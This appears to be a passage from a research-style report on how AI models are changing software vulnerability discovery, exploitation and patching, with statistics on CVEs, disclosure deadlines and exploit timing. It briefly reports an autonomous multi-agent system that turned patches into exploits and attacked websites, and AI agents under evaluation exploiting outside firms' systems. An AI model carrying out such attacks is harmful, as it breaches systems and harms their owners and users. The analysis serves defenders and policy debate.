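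At the RAND study's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that anyone else would find a given flaw within 18 days is about 0.3 per cent. At the 20 per cent a year that other researchers estimated, it is about 1 per cent. In the PHP case, two other groups found the flaw in that time. One case isn't enough to reject either rate, especially a case that became famous partly because so many people found the flaw. The three finds were also not fully independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme and anyone could read the old bug reports. Accounts differ on whether Wiz found the same flaws as Calif or a related one with the same cause.

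All the groups used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale, though Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This fits Vlcek's prediction that people who put similar questions to the same few models will find the same flaws. Calif explains its own success differently. Austin told OKDIARIO's sources that he had used no special models or tools, and that the key was knowing the history of PHP's flaws. He also cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Calif was well placed to know that history, because Esser had joined the firm by May 2026, as Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports. Both explanations may hold. Expert knowledge got Calif to the flaw first, 18 days before an agent found it by accident.

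Most of the skill in this case went into turning the weakness into a working exploit. People had known about the weakness for years but judged it too hard to exploit, and Tzadik said that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". Exploiting it had seemed to require rare talent, but once AI models that anyone could rent were able to do it, several groups succeeded at about the same time.

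### What a secret is worth when others are searching

Suppose a spy agency had found the PHP flaw on 1 August and told nobody. It would have had the flaw to itself for about ten days, and PHP would have published the fix after 81 days because others had reported the flaw. The average exploit in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years. An agency that attacked at once could still have entered a huge number of servers in 81 days, so finding the flaw first would have been very valuable to it, but much less valuable to an agency that wanted to keep the flaw for a war several years away.

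Another party may have known about the flaw before the leak of 20 October. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit it about four days before the fixes came out, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, and those attempts came before the leak. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone in the large group of firms and agencies preparing the response. Amazon says it does not know which, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, AI found the flaws before any attacker did, but it has offered no evidence that outsiders can check.

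Rediscovery does the most damage to long chains, where skilled attackers have their largest lead. If the yearly rate rose from the RAND study's figure to a hypothetical 50 per cent, the chance that all three flaws in a chain stayed secret for a year would fall from 84 per cent to about 13. The attacker would then have to keep replacing flaws, and a lead would depend more on how fast the attacker could build new exploits than on the ones already built.

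A lead that rests on a private model should last longer, since rivals can't use the model, but the evidence for this is thin. Calif audited FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched it with Mythos Preview, and in May reported 15 more kernel flaws, three of which allowed control over a network. In October it published an exploit that gives full control of OpenBSD through a 37-year-old flaw, ten years older than the most serious flaw found in Anthropic's thousand runs. Anthropic may have found some of these flaws and kept quiet until the fixes came out. If it didn't find them, the strongest model of April missed serious flaws in both systems.

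Experts disagree about whether new flaws will keep turning up at this rate. OpenAI expects findings like PHP2Shell to "increase sharply in the coming months", according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy also expects more old bugs to surface, but thinks there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Lbath and colleagues cite one earlier study that found no clear sign of flaws running out in mature software, and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. On 23 October, two days after the emergency fixes, PHP's maintainers warned of a third, related flaw, which affects fully patched servers with an unusual configuration. This is slight evidence that flaws will keep turning up.

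## What public records show about flaws and attacks

Evidence of whether anyone has used a flaw to break in comes from victims, investigators and public catalogues of attacks, not from an AI system's report of the flaw. Two attacks from before the recent surge in AI-found flaws show how far a single exploit can spread and how much the skill required varies across the work behind it.

### A stolen exploit and a two-month-old patch

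The US National Security Agency built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing. Windows miscalculated how much space part of a request needed, so data overflowed into neighbouring memory. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit for anyone to download.

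On 12 May 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers. It encrypted their files and demanded at least $300 to restore them. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 National Health Service trusts, and the government later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million.

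NotPetya followed on 27 June. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which had taken over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to send malware to the program's customers. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue, with a second leaked exploit, and with passwords it copied from the memory of infected computers. It could therefore take passwords from one unpatched machine and use them to get into patched ones. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million.

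Finding the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya used, and writing a reliable exploit for it, took one of the best-resourced hacking organisations in the world. Reusing the exploit took far less skill. WannaCry's writers left in a web address that worked as an off switch, and had no good way to tell which victims had paid. A British researcher triggered the switch on the first day by registering the address. The writers collected about $140,000, or roughly 70 cents per victim, which fits Herley's point that turning access into money is hard. NotPetya's makers needed more skill than WannaCry's, mainly to break into the accounting firm and to spread through stolen passwords.

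As in the copying model, the NSA did the one-time work of developing the exploit, and two other groups reused it. Both attacks also spread as far as they did partly because some owners had not installed a patch that was two months old when WannaCry struck and more than three months old when NotPetya did.

### One file-transfer program, more than 2,700 victims

The criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a flaw in the program MOVEit on 27 May 2023, during a holiday weekend in the United States and four days before the maker, Progress Software, published a fix. The group used the flaw to send commands to the program's database and install a back door for stealing files. The security firm Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 organisations and over 90 million people whose data the group had taken.

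Internet scans at the time found only about 2,500 to 3,000 MOVEit servers. Many victims had never used the program, but a supplier such as a payroll company held their data on one of those servers. The breach of the National Student Clearinghouse, which keeps records for American colleges, exposed data from nearly 900 institutions. The exploit's reach depended on both the number of servers and how much of other people's data each one held.

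Nobody has a reliable figure for the damage. IBM estimated that breaches in 2023 cost an average of $165 per stolen record, which would come to about $15 billion for 90 million people. But that average comes from much smaller breaches, where the cost per record is higher, so the true total is probably much lower. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, expected Cl0p to collect $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a few large payments.

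The MOVEit flaw was an SQL injection, one of the oldest and best-understood kinds of web flaw. The consultancy Kroll found signs that Cl0p had been testing ways to exploit MOVEit since July 2021. The group had already attacked other file-transfer products. Its advantage came from picking a program that held valuable data, automating the theft and waiting for a weekend when few people were watching. A test of exploit writing would not measure most of these abilities, which took patience and experience.

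Both cases are famous because they were so large, so they reveal little about the typical flaw.

### 89,749 records in ten months

The best source on ordinary flaws is the CVE list, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Software makers, open-source projects and security firms issue its records. Lbath and colleagues examined the 304,028 records published from 2018 to the end of October 2026. They noted who issued each record, the flaw's type and severity score, and anyone credited with finding it. Where possible, they worked out the flaw's age from the software release that introduced it.

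In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, researchers matched public records of software flaws to public collections of exploit code and to a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They chose what to test by drawing seven predictions from 503 statements by AI companies, software maintainers, government agencies and others.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
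|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (full year) | 2,290 (January to October) |
| Share rated high or critical | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |

The monthly count of vulnerability records nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, accounted for two-thirds of the increase, but counts rose for every class of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest issuers. Records that makers and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year since 2019, while records from outside researchers and bounty programmes rose only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues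 infer that the owners of code have gained most so far from using AI to search for flaws.

Records that name an AI system make up less than a twentieth of the increase. Most records don't name any tool, so the true share is unknown but at least this large. More records also don't necessarily mean more useful flaws. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) reports Google's warning that automated numbering can inflate the totals. The Linux kernel had about 5,000 records in the 20 months that Google studied, and Google saw no attacker exploit any of those flaws as a zero-day.

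Severity scores have also risen, but the rise began before 2026. With the set of issuers held constant, the share of flaws rated high or critical went from 38 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024, 46 per cent in 2025 and 57 per cent in July to October 2026. Google's own risk rating puts only about 3 per cent of new flaws in its high-risk group, so a flaw can have a high severity score without Google expecting attackers to use it.

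The two analyses also seem to differ on whether AI finds more severe flaws. In Google's figures, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), 50 per cent of the flaws it attributes to AI let an attacker run code on the target over a network, against 26 per cent of the rest. Lbath and colleagues found that records naming an AI system were about as severe as other records from the same issuers. The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference. Google compared AI finds with all other flaws, and it says that researchers tend to point AI systems at critical software. Comparing records within the same issuers removes much of that effect.

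Issuers are also reporting more serious flaws that are at least ten years old. Between July and October 2026 the monthly rate was 6 to 11 times the 2025 average, depending on the kind of software. Most of this increase came from the overall rise in records, since the share of old flaws among those with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Ages are known for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2 to 3 per cent of others. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of flaws running out in the code they could date, which slightly favours the view that flaws are dense.

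### Ten thousand finders

The number of people and groups credited with finding flaws rose 2.6-fold in a year, while the number of records crediting them rose 2.1-fold, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer flaws. The share of credits going to first-time finders fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped to 70 per cent in 2026.

This is what we would expect from Schneier's argument about skill and ability. In an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, he recalls that in 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He writes that this was partly bravado, but that such attacks did require skill at the time. He thinks most of today's AI systems, including many far from the best, can carry out attacks with little direction, though they all do better when skilled people use them.

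If he is right, newcomers now do work that once took years of practice, and a skilled person gains less from being able to do it unaided. But the CVE list is indirect evidence. Only 43 per cent of the 2026 records name a finder, and a name that appears for the first time may belong to an experienced researcher who has changed employer or used a different spelling. Records that name an AI system come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter, so it is unclear how many of the newcomers used AI.

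The newcomers also reported what they found, which is different from attacking. A credited flaw may be as hard to exploit as the memory weakness in PHP was for years. Schneier worries more about people with ability who do not belong to a profession or share its rules. They have no reason to appear on a list of credits.

### Three ways to time an attack

Better tools could show up as faster attacks, since someone who can build an exploit quickly can use it before owners install the fix. Two public figures on this differ, but both can be right because they measure different things. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between disclosure and attack has not noticeably shortened. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the average attack now starts a week before the patch comes out.

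| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record published | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch released | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck, a security data firm | CVE record published | Earliest known evidence of attack | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

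Mandiant's average time to exploit fell to 44 days in 2020 and early 2021 and to 32 days in 2021–22, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. It was 5 days in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025. The average can be negative only because it includes zero-days, so it depends on the mix of zero-days and N-days as well as on attackers' speed.

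The average time from patch to exploit can fall without any attacker becoming faster if the share of zero-days rises. Suppose attackers exploit each zero-day 20 days before its patch and each N-day 50 days after. If 62 per cent of exploited flaws are zero-days, the average is about 7 days after the patch. If 70 per cent are, it is 1 day. The actual share rose from 62 per cent in 2021–22 to 70 per cent (97 of 138 exploited flaws) in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

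The mix does not explain the whole series, because it barely changed between 2020 and 2022, when the average fell from 44 days to 32. Mandiant's researchers took this as a sign that attackers really were getting faster. But a mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. One attack that began a year before the patch offsets 52 attacks that each began a week after it.

Lbath and colleagues measure the time until CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue, which may be well after the first attack. They include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, so faster attacks could raise the median. For example, if attackers went from taking 200 days to exploit a certain kind of flaw to taking 60, those flaws would enter the sample as slow cases. The data end with flaws published by mid-July 2026, before the release of the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

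Two other figures from the study do not depend on the 90-day median. Between 24 and 30 per cent of the flaws in each year's sample were listed on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend over time. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, though attackers may keep their exploits private.

### Fewer early attacks, more in the first month

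VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers every flaw for which the firm first saw evidence of an attack in the first half of 2026, regardless of the flaw's age. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE record | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
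| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years after | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years after | 12.6% | 11.1% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that the median time from the publication of a flaw's record to an attack fell from 120 days to 80. The median fell mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than two years old. In both periods, attackers exploited about 38 per cent of the flaws within the first month. Within that month, attacks became rarer on or before the day of publication and more common in the following weeks.

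These changes would make sense if AI helps attackers exploit published flaws more than it helps them find zero-days. But the share of attacks on or before the day of publication was 23.6 per cent in 2024 (Garrity 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*), so the fall in 2026 may only be a return to that level.

### More zero-days, and still more N-days

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts exploited flaws from January 2025 to August 2026 but does not measure speed. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the main figures. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average of zero-days rose from 8 to 11.

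August had 22 zero-days. Without it, the average for 2026 would be a little over 9 a month, so that month accounts for about half of the rise. The yearly totals also vary without much of a trend. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's caution that a burst of attacks by one group, or a vendor's release schedule, can easily change the monthly figures.

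Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, and it revises past totals when it learns of earlier attacks. The count leaves out flaws that skilled attackers exploit without being detected. A higher count could reflect more attacks or better detection, and the counts for recent months may still rise.

N-days increased faster than zero-days. Subtracting zero-days from Google's monthly average of all exploited flaws leaves about 2.5 N-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to quickly turn patches and published sample code into exploits. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI models are not yet good enough to find many important ones or that attackers are finding them and keeping them hidden. He thinks the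 second is less likely because so many defenders are looking.

The clearest example of an AI-led attack fits the N-day explanation. Google found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents that compared code from before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google described this as the first attack it had observed in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system used models running on the operator's own machines, so no AI company could block its requests.

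Lbath and colleagues report that in 2026 AI agents under evaluation also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in outside companies' systems, but know of no source that attributes a measurable share of criminal break-ins to AI agents. Much of the fall in Mandiant's average also came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures.

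### One flaw in 73

In November 2026, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that 1,363 of the year's first 100,000 CVEs were known to have been exploited, according to CNA (2026). That is about one in 73, compared with Google's figure of one in 431 for January to August. VulnCheck's much higher count suggests that both totals depend heavily on where the counters look.

Neither figure is the conversion rate, because attackers may leave a flaw alone if it is too hard to exploit, if no outsider can reach it, or if they already have an easier way into the same software. Mythos Preview exploited about 5 per cent of the flaws in ExploitGym with the main mitigations on, although those flaws were not a random sample of CVEs. If even that rate held more widely, attackers would be ignoring most of the flaws they could use, as Allodi and colleagues predicted for mass attackers.

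The figure of 1,363 is also too low, because it leaves out secret attacks and because many of the flaws had been public for only a few weeks, and attacks often start later than that. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, about 61 per cent of first known attacks came more than a month after the CVE record. The count is rising quickly. VulnCheck had seen 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, some of them from earlier years. If the two counts follow similar rules, at least 868 more came in the following four and a half months, more than twice the weekly rate of the first half of the year.

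Attacks have so far grown more slowly than disclosures or at about the same rate. VulnCheck put newly exploited flaws at 1.9 per cent of new CVEs in the first half of 2025 and 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, and Bressers's figure is also 1.4 per cent. Attackers had exploited a similar share of the flaws that AI tools found, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing, VulnCheck traced 126 to published CVEs, and only one of those had a confirmed attack.

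A searcher who gets better at finding average flaws therefore gains little access. If someone found 20 flaws at random and each had a 1 in 73 chance of ever being useful to an attacker, the chance that at least one was useful would be about 24 per cent. Finding 10 per cent more flaws would raise that chance to 26 per cent. Someone who can recognise the useful flaw, or who searches only software that exposes valuable data, has much better odds, as Cl0p did.

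Several groups of attackers can exploit the same flaw at once if the product is a useful target. In early 2026 an AI agent from the firm Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. Flaws in edge and security appliances, which sit between a company's network and the internet, made up 14 per cent of those Google saw attackers exploit in 2026.

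Exploits were the most common way in among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32 per cent. Deceptive phone calls accounted for 11 per cent, and access left over from an earlier break-in for 10 per cent. Being much better at finding and exploiting flaws helps an attacker with intrusions that begin with an exploit, but the others mostly require different skills.

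Skill at staying hidden after a break-in may also bring large returns. Intruders in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, but for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Some spies stayed for nearly 400 days using malware that ran in the memory of network devices, where ordinary security tools could not detect it. Comparing the medians does not isolate the effect of skill, because criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves and spies do not. Still, a spy who stays for 122 days has almost nine times as long to copy files after a single break-in as an intruder who stays for 14 days.

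## How patching and defence limit what a flaw is worth

Few flaws give an intruder 122 days inside a network, partly because makers fix flaws and owners install the fixes. For the album server, someone has to report the missing length check, the maker has to publish a patch, and a thousand firms have to install it. An attacker who knows about the flaw can use it until the last firm installs the patch, so each delay makes the flaw worth more.

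### Most reports sent in bulk stay open

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix in programmes that search for flaws in other people's software. Some programmes send maintainers a few reports that people have checked carefully, while others send hundreds or thousands. Projects that join OSS-Fuzz instead receive its findings as part of their own routine.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed | Share |
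|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Owner's routine | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
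| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

AI did not create this gap, since Syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel automatically, had its low share before language models were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues also warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in how many of their reports are valid or serious, so how a report arrives does not account for the whole difference.

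Anthropic's 5 per cent partly reflects timing. Garrity of VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November 2026, 4,613 of which had appeared since his September analysis, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Many maintainers had therefore had only weeks to respond. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws among the 5,087 it had reported to 680 projects, which leaves about seven in eight still open. Garrity found only 217 that the ledger marked as fixed.

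Some of those reports don't need a fix, but somebody has to read them to find out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

The time software makers take to fix the flaws they do fix has changed little since 2016. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the makers, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, Lbath and colleagues found a median of 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. The median also leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, so a growing backlog would not raise it.

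Google's Chrome team was faster. Its median time for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder, perhaps because those reports were more urgent or came with better test cases.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells only the maker, waits a fixed time, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the details. Under a 120-day limit, the median time taken has stayed just below the limit for a decade. This suggests that many makers work to the deadline, which is an argument for shortening it.

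Two prominent finders of software flaws updated their disclosure timelines in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the change at Google's Project Zero, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high or critical severity and 45 for the rest |
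| Extra time for users to install a fix | None (was 30 days) | 30 days (was 45) |

The main reason both give is that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw during the wait. At the RAND study's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of that happening within 90 days is about 1.4 per cent. At an illustrative rate of 50 per cent a year, the chance would be about 16 per cent, and a 30-day wait would cut it to under 6 per cent. But the shorter wait helps defenders only if the maker has a fix ready by day 30. Otherwise, attackers learn about the flaw that day, before there is a fix.

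Silvanovich thinks the extra 30 days for users to install a patch no longer protect anyone, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Anthropic still withholds full technical details for 30 days after a fix. They also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it does but not how likely an attacker is to find it, so Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws.

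Vendors raised two objections when Project Zero consulted them. A tight deadline could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by others. Some may also stop trying to meet a deadline that is plainly out of reach. Silvanovich says this is why the deadline is being shortened in stages.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who switched off WannaCry, made the sharper objection that volunteer maintainers will eventually burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

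Her reply is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for a few excellent reports, but weak evidence that a maintainer can meet it after getting 45 reports of uneven quality from one company and more from others. She accepts part of this, writing that makers may reasonably treat poor reports differently. Anthropic says it will agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, and will include a patch or workaround where it can. It also let some of its 90-day deadlines pass without publishing, and gave those maintainers another 30 days.

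Linux maintainers have gone further than either company. According to Lbath and colleagues, the maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

### Working backwards from the fix

An attacker who compares the album software before and after the patch, a technique called patch diffing, can see the new length check. They can confirm the flaw by uploading a long title to both versions and seeing that only the old one crashes. They then have to build the exploit. Patch diffing is harder when the maker publishes only the compiled program, because the attacker has to compare machine code, which lacks the names and structure that make source code readable.

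Attackers can sometimes see a fix before users can install it. Mozilla puts Firefox fixes in its public source code and ships them to users later. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the median gap was 19 days for 18 patches to the browser's JavaScript engine in early 2026.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic used those 18 patches to measure how fast AI models can do this work. Each model received the code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. A crash counted only if the input crashed the old copy but not the new one. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret that the engine should have protected.

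They repeated the exercise with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, where the models had to work from compiled code. Each exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox: crashes, out of 18 | Firefox: exploits | Windows: crashes, out of 21 | Windows: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The pattern is the same as in the controlled tests. Mythos Preview was about 1.3 times as good as Opus 4.8 at reaching the Firefox flaws and four times as good at exploiting them. It was also more dependable in a separate test with 50 attempts per flaw, producing a crash every time on seven of the 18 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8.

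Mythos Preview's first Firefox crash took about 12 minutes and its first exploit just under an hour. All eight exploits took about 12 hours in total. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model fees. For comparison, Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it patches, and owners use such ratings to decide which patches to install first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one rated unlikely. Ratings based on human effort may therefore understate the risk from attackers who use AI.

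These results come from Anthropic, which makes the models, and the exploits are not complete attacks. The Firefox exploits again ran without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also leave out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The recorded time from disclosure to attack has not clearly shortened yet. But the ability has already spread beyond Anthropic. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out.

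### Forty-three days to install

Installing patches is slower than any of this. Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

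If organisations finished fixing only a quarter of these flaws, the 43 days presumably cover only that quarter, and the typical flaw stayed open for longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days from a different data set. Verizon's figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, so the large number of flaws found by AI in 2026 cannot have caused the slowdown.

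Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the typical organisation had 16 flaws from the CISA catalogue to deal with in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Even the best organisations fixed only 30 to 40 per cent of them in the first week. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, thinks asking people to patch faster no longer makes sense, and recommends limiting what an intruder can reach.

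Automatic updates speed up patching but still leave many machines unpatched for weeks. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half the machines, while manual updates took 41 days.

Slow patch installation has an odd effect on returns to skill. Suppose owners install a patch at a steady rate, and one attacker can turn it into an exploit in 12 hours while another needs two weeks.

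| Time for half the servers to install the fix | Still open after 12 hours | Still open after two weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 99% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 days | 89% | 4% | 23 |

When owners take 43 days to install a fix, the faster attacker reaches only about a quarter more servers than the slower one. When they take three days, the slower attacker gets almost nothing, while the faster one still gets most of the servers if it attacks immediately. Faster patching therefore reduces every attacker's gains but makes a lead in speed worth far more. To stop the faster attacker as well, owners would have to install fixes within hours, which carries its own risks.

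### How far rushed patches explain the outages

In mid-November 2026, several American institutions had failures within a few days. Microsoft's email and meeting services were down for more than 24 hours. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and payments at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, ran late. Many commentators attributed the failures to a rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

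*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) and *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* (HeadTopics, relaying an Associated Press report) give the organisations' and officials' explanations for the outages.

| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer |
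| Federal Aviation Administration | Work to replace copper wire with fibre, which flooded an older system with data |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Only the last has been officially and directly linked to security patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to come back up after being patched for the PHP flaws. Replacing copper wire clearly had nothing to do with security, and Microsoft did not say whether its network fix did.

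*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks also blamed the patches. Other claims are inferences. Senator Mark Warner thought the disruptions were a consequence of AI's effect on security, and the former White House adviser Anne Neuberger said of the NSA outage, "I suspect that is what occurred here" (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

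The mechanism is plausible, though the evidence for these particular cases is thin. CNA, citing the security firm Qualys, reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws by the middle of November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, an owner who installed 60 would have about a 6 per cent chance of an outage, and one who installed 1,200 would have about a 70 per cent chance. Makers bundle many fixes into one update, so the real risk grows more slowly. But a careful owner who knows that only about one flaw in 73 has been useful to attackers has good reason to wait and test.

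### Barriers that hold when a patch is late

Since some flaws will always be open, defenders also try to make them worth less. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 such measures and rated it strong for only one, memory-safe programming languages.

In an older language such as C, the programmer has to remember to check the length of the photo title, whereas a memory-safe language such as Rust checks it automatically. In Rust, a 500-character title causes an error or stops the program, but cannot spill into neighbouring memory. The attacker may still be able to crash the album site, but no amount of skill can turn that crash into a weird machine. Anderson hoped in 2001 that a better compiler might remove a whole class of bugs at once, and memory-safe languages come close to doing that.

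Google has used memory-safe languages for new code in Android, its phone operating system. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76 per cent of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025, though a rise in other kinds of bug would also lower this share. The evidence also concerns new code, so it is a poor guide to the old flaws that are now surfacing. Language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust. A memory-safe language would not have prevented the MOVEit flaw, which let attackers send commands to a database.

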